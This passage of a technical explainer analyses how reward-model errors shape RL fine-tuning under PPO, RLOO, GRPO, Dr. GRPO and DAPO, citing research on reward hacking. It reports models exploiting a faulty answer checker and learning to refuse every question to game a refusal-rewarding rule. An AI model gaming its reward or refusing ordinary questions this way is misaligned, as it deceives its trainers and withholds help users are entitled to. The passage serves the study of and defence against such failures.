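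A moderate score for a bad answer can also do harm, even if the proxy still ranks the best answer first. Suppose the middling answer is really worth 0 and the proxy scores it 0.5. Training takes the same path as before, so the policy spends most of training giving a worthless answer. It eventually finds the best answer, so someone who looked only at the fully trained policy would see no fault in the reward.

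Other errors make little difference. An answer that scores below the policy's initial average usually loses probability whatever its exact score. Scoring the worst answer 0.1 instead of 0 raises the average to 0.23, but that answer still loses probability. Underrating the best answer is the exception, because training then makes that answer less likely.

Errors on improbable answers also have little effect at first. In the earlier example of a reward model that gave nonsense a 10, the best policy under a weak KL penalty wrote nonsense 69% of the time. But the starting policy writes nonsense only once in 10,000 answers, so its initial pull is about 0.001, and about one in twenty batches of 500 answers contains any. A policy gradient can therefore take a long time to reach the bad policy that maximises its objective.

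Shang and colleagues prove a bound for such errors. They compare a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the true reward, where the two rewards differ only on a set of answers $\mathcal{Z}$. The policies' probabilities for any group of answers differ by at most $\epsilon$ up to time $T$ if the initial probability of $\mathcal{Z}$ satisfies

$$\pi_0(\mathcal{Z}) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}.$$

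Here $\Delta$ is the largest reward error and $B$ is the largest length of the feature vectors that describe the answers. In the three-answer example, $B = 1$. With $\Delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the affected answers can start with a combined probability of about one in a million if training lasts one unit of time, but only about one in 24 billion if it lasts two. The example needed at least 36 units of time. The bound proves that sufficiently rare errors are harmless over a fixed period, but it is far too strict to guarantee this for a realistic training run.

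### When a low score for a decent answer helps

The main theorem in the same paper concerns the helpful error, in which a middling answer gets too low a score. If the best answer has initial probability $p$, training on the true reward takes time at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$, while training with the middling answer marked down takes time at most proportional to $1/p$. The gap between these times grows without limit as $p$ shrinks.

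However, making the best answer 10,000 times rarer only doubles the guaranteed ratio. The proof also assumes that the policy gives the middling answer about 90% of the time from the start. The three-answer example doesn't meet that condition but shows the same delay, so the delay evidently also occurs outside the theorem's assumptions.

Real answers also share features, and this can reverse the result. A mathematical solution with one slip shares most of its steps with a correct solution, so reinforcing the flawed one may make the correct one more likely too. Shang and colleagues prove that when the two answers are extremely similar, a middling score may be necessary for the policy to reach the best answer. When their features point in opposite directions, the middling answer delays the best one even longer and can block it permanently.

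The analysis also simplifies the setting to a single prompt and a policy whose logits are linear in fixed features. It uses exact gradients instead of sample estimates and has no KL penalty.

An experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model tested the idea under realistic conditions. Every prompt came with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave one point only when the response met both. When one constraint was much easier for the starting model than the other, the model could end up learning only the easy one with partial credit, but it learned both with the stricter reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked.

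Partial credit is sometimes better than a stricter reward that requires the model to meet both constraints. In some runs with very unequal constraints, the model learned to meet both with partial credit but not with the stricter reward. The stricter reward also gives a model almost nothing to learn from if it almost never meets both constraints.

### Predicting which reward model will work

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the better answer the higher score. This measure counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues proposed a version that doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the worse answer scores below the policy's average, since such an answer is unlikely to gain probability.

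They trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and using it to choose a reward model usually lost less of the possible gain. But the rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to comparisons of improbable answers did not consistently help, although the theory suggests it should.

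All the measures were much worse at predicting results when the researchers computed them on a public benchmark instead of the training prompts. So although the theory explains why accuracy is a poor guide, it doesn't yet provide a good replacement.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still teach slowly if it gives the policy's usual answers nearly equal scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy:

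$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big].$$

They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy, however accurate the proxy is.

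Rescaling the scores doesn't always solve the problem. Most of a reward model's range may go to separating sensible text from gibberish that the policy never writes. Its scores then vary widely across a mixed dataset but hardly at all across the policy's own answers. GRPO in its usual form divides by the standard deviation within each group of sampled answers, which would enlarge these small differences along with any noise in them.

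Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a separate reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate but unhelpful reward by shrinking the differences between the true scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the seven rewards, all normalised to the same scale.

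| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with shrunken differences | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the reward with shrunken differences raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first two passes through the prompts, training on a proxy beat training on the true reward. Across the five proxies and the reward with shrunken differences, the true reward's rise after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only six rewards, and the negative one depends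 partly on the reward that the researchers designed to be accurate and slow.

The proxies lost their early advantage with longer training, because the true reward stopped rising sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell. More accurate reward models tended to need less KL divergence to reach a given true reward. High reward variance therefore speeds up learning even when the reward is wrong, but accuracy matters more as training continues.

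The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that is good for one language model can be poor for another. In a separate experiment with four public reward models, the best choice changed with the starting policy. One of the four had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. Best-of-$n$ sampling avoids the variance problem because it uses only the order of the scores. With this method, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however close together its scores are.

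In the three-answer example, learning under the true reward slows down once nearly every answer is the middling one and the reward variance has fallen from 0.064 to about 0.011. Initial variance does not explain the delay, because learning is faster under the wrong reward even though its variance starts at only 0.020.

### When an error reverses the update

A reward error changes only the size of the update unless it flips the sign of an answer's advantage, in which case it trains the policy in the wrong direction.

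A wrong score for one answer can also flip the sign of another answer's advantage, because it shifts the average. Suppose four answers deserve scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 1.5, so the answer worth 2 has an advantage of 0.5. If the reward model gives the best answer 7 instead of 3, the average rises to 2.5, and the answer worth 2 has an advantage of −0.5 even though its score is correct.

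Byun and Perrault (2024), in *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks*, treated advantages with flipped signs as mislabelled training examples. Some flips come from the reward model. One reward model they examined gave very different scores to two empty summaries, and the higher score, 6.66, was above their trained policy's average of 6.13. Other flips come from the algorithm itself, because PPO implementations often subtract the average advantage of a batch. This subtraction flipped the signs of more than 5% of samples in Atari games and usually more than 10% in simulated robot tasks.

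One remedy, borrowed from image classification, adds a second loss term that has the greatest effect when the policy is undecided between actions. With 10% of the rewards flipped at random, PPO with this term beat ordinary PPO in 19 of 22 Atari games, compared with 16 of 22 without added noise. The term also raised a summarisation model's win rate from 43% to 53%, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. However, random flips are a mild test because a policy can't learn to exploit them as it can a reward model's consistent mistakes.

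### Discounting fragile signs

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate how easily each answer's sign could flip. The last layer of a typical reward model multiplies a vector of features $h$ by a vector of weights $w$. An answer's advantage within a group is then $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. A change of length $\epsilon$ in the weights can alter this advantage by at most $\epsilon \lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert$, so the smallest change that could flip its sign has length

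$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.4, but the first answer's features are at a distance of 2 from the average and the second's are at a distance of 8. Their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.2 and 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first answer's advantage shrinks to 0.2, and the second's becomes −0.4. The method therefore reverses the most fragile updates and shrinks the others. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the researchers set $\epsilon$ so that the method reversed 40% of the updates in each batch.

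They compared the method with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of the scores, and with three other defences against reward hacking. The table shows how often a judge preferred each policy's answers to reference answers. A larger reward model judged the two smaller policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the others.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | Best of the other defences | SignCert-PO |
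|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings. In the sixth, it clearly lost to BSPO, which also changes how the reward model is trained. On the instruction task, ordinary Dr. GRPO made both policies worse, whereas SignCert-PO improved them. SignCert-PO added almost no running time because the reward model had already computed the features.

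Measurements during training support the explanation. With Dr. GRPO, the reward model's accuracy on the 1-billion-parameter policy's answers fell towards chance level (50%), and the share of wrong signs grew. With SignCert-PO, accuracy stayed around 60%. Stopping Dr. GRPO at its best point would not have closed the gap, because its peak was lower than SignCert-PO's final result.

SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty, since both methods collapsed when the penalty was very weak. Its benefit was largest when the reward model was trained on only 116,000 comparisons, and shrank with more data. The researchers also chose every method's settings by the judge's win rate, which a developer without access to the true reward could not do.

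A sign can be wrong even when it is hard to flip. For example, if a reward model firmly overrates long answers, a small change in its last layer won't reveal the mistake. In the experiments, the sign matched the judge's assessment more often for answers with a larger $\Delta_j$, so $\Delta_j$ helps detect errors, but it can't detect all of them.

### Training on many possible rewards

A small set of comparisons usually fits many different reward functions. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) presents PG-BROIL, a policy gradient that trains on a whole distribution of them. If $v(\pi, R)$ is the policy's expected return under a possible reward $R$, the objective is

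$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_R\big[v(\pi,R)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[v(\pi,R)\big].$$

The second term, the conditional value at risk, is the policy's average return under the rewards that are worst for it. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it covers the worst 10% of the distribution.

In one task, a robot arm can pass through a region of uncertain value. It assigns each step there an 80% chance of a bonus of 2, a 10% chance of a penalty of 2 and a 10% chance of no effect. The average is 1.4, and the average over the worst tenth of outcomes is −2. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, a step in the region is worth $0.8 \times 1.4 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.72$, so the arm should enter. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a step is worth −0.3, so the arm should stay out.

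Only the weights in the policy update change. The algorithm collects one batch of behaviour, scores it under every possible reward, and finds the rewards under which the current policy does worst. It then averages the advantages across rewards, weighting each reward by its probability times $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/(1-\alpha)$ if it is among the worst and times $\lambda$ otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, these multipliers are 5.5 and 0.5, so the worst rewards, which have a combined probability of 10%, receive 55% of the weight. This needs more computation but no extra interaction with the environment.

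PG-BROIL helped most when the preferences were ambiguous. In a simulated clean-up task, a robot had to collect rubbish and avoid a grey border, and it learned from only three comparisons of demonstrations. With PG-BROIL, the robot collected 8.4 pieces per episode on average. When trained on the single most likely reward, it collected 2.6, because that reward also gave a little credit for staying in the white area, and the robot mostly stayed there. When trained on the average of the possible rewards, it collected 1.6. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, and no other method exceeded 1.7.

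Both results use the best $\lambda$ that the researchers tried. Training sometimes became unstable with $\lambda$ near zero, and in a navigation task, $\lambda = 0$ gave a worse average and tail than $\lambda = 0.2$. Each possible reward was a weighted sum of two or three hand-chosen features. Like an ensemble of reward models, the method can't protect against an error that all the possible rewards share.

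### What a greedy learner does with the same error

A policy gradient changes an answer's probability in proportion to how likely the answer already is. A greedy value-based learner picks whichever action has the highest estimated value, regardless of how likely it was to pick that action before. Suppose a policy resembles the one in the three-answer example, except that it gives a worthless answer once in 1,000 times, and the reward model scores that answer 1.5. The policy gradient's initial pull toward the worthless answer is about 0.0013, roughly a seventieth of its pull toward the middling answer. Once a greedy learner has estimated the worthless answer's value at 1.5, it chooses that answer every time, apart from any random exploration.

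The same property makes a greedy learner faster when the reward is right. Once it has tried all three answers and learned their true values, it immediately picks the best one, whereas the policy gradient needs about 145 units of time to give that answer with probability one half. The policy gradient reacts slowly to a rare good answer for the same reason that it reacts slowly to a mistaken high score.

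A greedy learner may also expose a reward error sooner. In the Atari experiments with DQN, overrated behaviour became common and appeared in the clips that raters compared, after which its score fell. A policy-gradient learner that rarely produces the behaviour gives raters little chance to correct its score. Greedy choice is therefore most dangerous when the reward model is frozen, because new comparisons can't correct it.

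Value-based learning adds errors of its own. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, but the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average, and a target that uses it passes the overestimate back to earlier states. Byun and Perrault cite Double DQN as a remedy. It uses one network to choose the action and another to evaluate it, so an error that made an action look best is less likely to enter the target. Double DQN doesn't correct errors in the learned reward, because both networks are trained on that reward.

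Soft actor-critic, a value-based method that isn't greedy, moves the policy toward action probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of its bonus for varied actions. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an action overestimated at 1.5 becomes 2.7 times as likely as one worth 1. This is a milder response than always choosing the overestimated action, as a greedy method would, but it still doesn't depend on how rarely the policy chose that action before.

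### A guarantee for uniformly small errors

Greedy methods can tolerate reward errors that are small everywhere. If every reward in an episode of $H$ steps is off by at most $g$, every policy's return is off by at most $gH$. The best policy under the wrong reward therefore loses at most $2gH$ in true return compared with the best policy under the true reward. With 100 steps and errors of at most 0.005, it loses at most 1.

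Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use this kind of tolerance to turn ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms into algorithms that learn from comparisons. They call an algorithm $g(\epsilon)$-robust if it finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best even when the reward of every trajectory, meaning a full sequence of states and actions, is off by up to $g(\epsilon)$. Their method puts an interface between the algorithm and the human:

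1. The interface keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the comparisons so far.
2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether these functions nearly agree on how it compares with a fixed reference trajectory. If they do, it returns one of their values.
3. If they disagree, a person compares the two trajectories many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward and removes the functions that no longer fit.

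The theorem states that if the algorithm is $g(\epsilon)$-robust and needs $C$ samples from the environment with ordinary rewards, it also needs only $C$ samples with this interface. The number of human comparisons is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, and $\alpha$ is now the smallest slope of the curve that converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference. The number of comparisons does not grow with $C$, so an algorithm that needs a great deal of experience doesn't need more human judgements for that reason.

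The researchers apply the theorem to UCBVI-BF and GOLF, two algorithms that learn values and act greedily on optimistic estimates, so the result gives no reason to prefer policy gradients. It also doesn't test whether an algorithm tolerates a changing reward, because the interface stores each reward it returns and returns the same one for repeated queries.

The guarantee rests on two strong assumptions, that the true reward is among the functions the interface considers and that the curve relating rewards to choices is known. Wang and colleagues prove that if the curve is unknown, comparisons may not identify the best policy, even with only two candidates. The same can happen if people always pick the better trajectory, because their choices then don't show how much better it is.

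The number of comparisons needed can also become very large. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the factor $1/\alpha^2$ is about 26 if the compared rewards differ by at most 1, but about 485 million if they can differ by 10. When one trajectory is far better, people choose it almost every time, so telling a difference of 9 from one of 10 takes an enormous number of comparisons.

The theorem's central condition limits the reward model's largest error, and most practical reward models don't meet it. The model that overrated nonsense was almost perfect on average, but its score for the nonsense was off by 11.

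## Differences within the policy-gradient family

Policy-gradient methods change an answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, so the effect of a reward error depends on how the method calculates advantages from scores. PPO, RLOO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO all learn from answers freshly sampled from the current policy, but they calculate advantages differently, so the same mistaken score can cause a much larger update with one method than with another.

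### How PPO limits each update

PPO collects a batch of answers and may make several updates on it before collecting the next. After the first update, the batch comes from a slightly older policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) warns that maximising the ordinary objective on such a batch would change the policy too much. PPO therefore calculates a ratio $\rho$ for each token, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. It then maximises

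$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the token's advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $A = 1$. Once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before, the objective stays at 1.2 however much its probability rises, so the token has no further effect on the gradient. If $A = -1$, its effect ends once the token is 0.8 times as likely.

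Clipping limits the damage a wrong score can do in one batch, but the ratio resets to 1 when the next batch starts from the new policy. If a mistaken score makes a token 20% more likely in every batch, a token with a probability of 1% reaches about 6% after ten batches and 38% after twenty.

PPO computes its advantages using a critic, which estimates the expected score from each partly written answer. When the setting $\lambda$ is low, these estimates largely replace the score that the finished answer received. When $\lambda = 1$, the critic is only a baseline, so an outdated critic does little harm.

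### Why language models started with PPO

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used PPO to train a language model on a reward learned from people. The researchers normalised the reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's answers. In one version, they kept collecting comparisons and periodically retrained the reward model. Without normalisation, this retraining could have changed the size of every advantage.

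PPO became the dominant algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback because it was stable and reliable, according to Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. It also uses a lot of memory, because a developer may have to keep four models loaded at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic, which is typically as large as the policy.

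### Dropping the critic

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models don't need most of PPO's protection against noisy updates, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, PPO earned the most reward at $\lambda = 1$ and less at each lower setting. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did not make the results worse.

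They proposed REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) instead. The policy writes $k$ answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

Each answer's baseline excludes that answer's own score, so the update is correct on average. There is also no critic to go out of date when the reward changes.

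The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers over reference answers. For each task, all the online methods used the same reward model.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
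| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Extra answers per prompt can't explain all of PPO's deficit, because simple REINFORCE also beat PPO. But something probably went wrong in the PPO run with Llama, where answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO. A better-tuned PPO might have reduced the deficit.

These results compare how well the methods learn from a reward model, not how well they tolerate its mistakes. Ahmadian and colleagues state that they did not study overoptimisation. When they added random noise to the scores, RLOO lost less reward than RAFT, a method that trains only on the best-scoring answer. They did not repeat that test with PPO.

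*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which also compares answers to the same prompt. Its developers wanted to avoid the cost of a critic. They also doubted that a critic could become accurate at every token when the reward model scores only the finished answer. GRPO subtracts the group's average score and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

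*DeepSeekMath* first used GRPO with learned reward models, although developers now associate it with automatic checks of mathematics and code. In the main run, the policy wrote 64 answers to each question, and its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The developers made only one update per batch, so the probability ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect. They also tried a version that retrains the reward model on the policy's newest answers, mixed with 10% older data, because they expected the old reward model to become inadequate.

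### Two groups of four scores

Suppose a reward model gives four answers to one prompt scores of 5, −1, −1 and −1, and four answers to another prompt scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49. The table gives the advantage of the highest-scoring answer in each group.

| Scores | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, −1, −1, −1 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.73 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.49 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 1.41 |

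Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average score without dividing by the spread. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that its advantages always equal RLOO's multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, which is three quarters for a group of four. Changing the learning rate makes up for this factor, so the two methods treat scores in the same way, whereas dividing by the spread, as GRPO does, changes what the policy learns.

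The score of 5 has 450 times the effect of the score of 0.51 under RLOO, but only 1.2 times the effect under GRPO. No answer in a group of $G$ can have a GRPO advantage above $\sqrt{G-1}$, so raising the 5 to 5 million would leave its advantage at 1.73. This cap is useful protection if the reward model occasionally gives a bad answer an enormous score. The cap rises with group size, to 7.9 for the groups of 64 answers used in *DeepSeekMath*.

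GRPO also exaggerates small differences in score. A gap of 0.01 may be only noise in the reward model, yet GRPO gives it almost as much weight as a gap of 6. Random noise favours different answers in different groups, so much of it cancels out over a long run, but a small, consistent preference does not. If a reward model adds 0.01 for every heading, RLOO barely responds, whereas GRPO makes a full-sized update whenever the answers are otherwise tied. Such ties should become more common as the policy's answers grow more alike.

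Dividing by the spread also makes GRPO's advantages independent of the reward's scale. If a new version of the reward model doubles every score, RLOO's advantages double but GRPO's stay the same. Since GRPO normally applies the KL penalty as a separate term, the balance between reward and penalty doesn't change either.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

When a program marks each answer 1 or 0, the effect of the division has an exact form. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers are marked right. Bay and Yearick show that GRPO's update for the prompt, before clipping and the KL penalty, is

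$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average direction that makes the right answers more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. Dr. GRPO uses $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. In a group of eight, an even split of right and wrong answers gives a multiplier of 0.50 under GRPO and 0.25 under Dr. GRPO. A single right answer gives 0.33 and 0.11, respectively. The even split therefore counts about 1.5 times as much as the group with one right answer under GRPO, and 2.3 times as much under Dr. GRPO.

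When one answer in a GRPO group of eight receives a different reward from the rest, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1 in an even split. The multiplier for the whole group, however, is largest for an even split. A practitioner's guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes GRPO as responding most strongly to prompts whose answers nearly all receive the same reward, which is true only of the single differing answer.

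The extra weight on lopsided groups can help. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that dividing by the standard deviation raises very easy and very hard problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

GRPO's division by the spread of rewards in a group increases the relative weight of a rare exploit, just as it does for a rare correct solution. Suppose a faulty checker accepts one wrong answer out of 64 and rejects the rest. Relative to an evenly split group, this group has a multiplier of about one quarter under GRPO and one sixteenth under Dr. GRPO, so GRPO gives the exploit about four times as much relative weight. The division reduces the effect of mistakes that make a group's spread unusually large, but magnifies mistakes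 in groups with an unusually small spread.

### Answer length and the DAPO changes

The original GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, explains the bias this causes. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token answer gets a penalty of 0.01, while each token of a 1,000-token answer gets only 0.001. Long wrong answers therefore lose probability more slowly. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones.

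Dr. GRPO removes both divisions. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, GRPO's answers kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped rising. Dr. GRPO kept their length under control and made wrong answers much shorter without lowering accuracy. All five popular open-source PPO implementations examined in the same study also divide by length, although PPO's formula does not. Published comparisons between PPO and other methods may therefore partly reflect this difference in the code.

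DAPO keeps GRPO's division by the spread but changes other steps. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), whose developers used DAPO to train models on mathematics, gives the full objective:

- It sets separate lower and upper limits for clipping. If the upper limit allowed a rise of 30% per batch instead of 20%, a token could become 14 times as likely in ten batches instead of six times. Mistakenly rewarded tokens would grow faster too.
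- It averages over all the tokens in a group, so a token has the same weight in a long answer as in a short one.
- It discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because they contain nothing to compare.

Discarding unanimous groups avoids a lot of wasted work with right-or-wrong rewards. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on their mathematics problems. This filter would do little with a learned reward, because a reward model rarely gives two different answers exactly the same score. The group with scores between 0.49 and 0.51 would pass the filter, and the division would then enlarge its tiny differences.

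### What developers use in 2026

PPO and GRPO are the main algorithms for this stage of training, according to *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026). GRPO owes much of its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with it. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment on efficient exploration used a variant of REINFORCE without a critic, but that was a research run with a Gemma model, so it isn't evidence of how the company trains Gemini.

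Readers can no longer tell from the name GRPO how a developer calculated the advantages. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics, names GRPO as its base algorithm. Its developers subtract the group average without dividing by the spread, as in Dr. GRPO, and use separate clipping limits, as in DAPO. They left out the KL penalty because the reference model did not fit in the memory of their two H100 processors. Hardware can thus limit which safeguards a developer uses, regardless of how reliable the reward is.

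### A comparison under an extreme reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared GRPO, RLOO and DAPO on a reward designed to be exploited. They trained Qwen models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer questions about images. Some questions were harmless and others were risky. The reward was a written rule that ignored both the image and the question:

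| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Contains the exact refusal "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" | +5 |
| Contains "sorry" or "cannot" but not the exact phrase | +1 |
| Anything else | −1 |

Answers longer than 15 words also lost 0.5 points for every five extra words. A policy could maximise this reward by refusing every question. A much larger Qwen model then judged which answers were reward hacking, excluding justified refusals of risky questions.

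GRPO had a hacking rate of 48–53% across the three model sizes, and RLOO had a rate of 67–68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% with 2 billion parameters to 48.5% with 4 billion and 45.5% with 8 billion. Yao and colleagues concluded that GRPO is the safest choice when a reward may be unreliable. They attribute this to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which dilutes extreme scores. In the first worked group, for example, the exact refusal gets an advantage of 6 under RLOO and 1.73 under GRPO.

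This explanation is plausible but incomplete. DAPO also divides by the spread, yet the smallest DAPO model hacked the reward as often as the smallest RLOO model. The researchers credit DAPO's separate clipping limits for its improvement with model size, but they report only one clipping range, 0.2. They also put the KL penalty inside the reward for RLOO, so the RLOO and GRPO runs differed in more than whether they divided by the spread.

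Differences in learning speed are another possible explanation. All three methods had the same learning rate and the same number of passes through the data, but with the smallest model RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. GRPO may have been at an earlier stage of the same process. RLOO's rate hardly varied with model size, which could mean that its policies already refused nearly everything and could not get worse. Comparing the methods at equal proxy reward would distinguish slower learning from greater tolerance.

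The result is also weak evidence about rewards learned from human feedback. A reward model normally gives graded scores and doesn't award six extra points for one exact sentence. Dividing by the spread suppresses outliers like that bonus. A reward model with small, consistent biases could reverse the ranking.

In the same paper, the quality of the reward made about as much difference as the algorithm. With GRPO and the 2-billion-parameter model, 42.6% of answers involved reward hacking when the written reward was based mainly on whether the model refused. The rate fell to 25.5% with a second reward that also compared the answer's words with a reference answer. With 32 billion parameters, the rates were 18.3% and 11.9%.

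Other experiments also show that GRPO offers no general protection against errors in the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with GRPO on a faulty checker. The checker accepted 69.5% of test answers before training and 99.4% afterwards, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This happened in all five runs, each of which used only 320 sampled answers. Before training, 56.2% of the answers that the checker accepted were wrong, so the model already had a high probability of exploiting the checker.

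That experiment also undermines a common reason for dropping the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that a learned reward needs the penalty because it is accurate only near its training data, but that a rule-based checker doesn't have this limit. However, a checker with a gap in its rules can still accept wrong answers if the policy finds the gap. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the familiar rise and fall of true quality for GRPO on legal questions, and attributes the fall partly to a switch in the kind of answer the policy gives.

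### Does GRPO amplify unreliable scores?

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO amplifies a reward model's least certain scores, which is nearly the opposite of Yao and colleagues' argument. In their example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip and the policy writes four answers. A concise, useful answer scores 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The group's average is 9, so GRPO gives the long answer an advantage of 1.66 and the useful one −0.15.

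The useful answer loses probability here because the group average is inflated, a problem for any method that uses the group as its baseline. Dividing by the spread doesn't contribute, since it multiplies every advantage in the group by the same number and so can't change a sign or the answers' relative importance. RLOO, which skips this division, would still give the long answer 14.7 and the useful one −1.3. PPO might avoid the problem. If its critic had learned to expect a score of 6 for such prompts, the useful answer would have an advantage of 2, although the long one would still have 14.

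Pan and colleagues propose a method called UARM. Their reward model predicts a range of plausible scores for each answer, and the width of the range provides an estimate of the noise variance, $\sigma_i^2$. They subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores to estimate how much of the spread is real, $\sigma_s^2$. The advantage becomes

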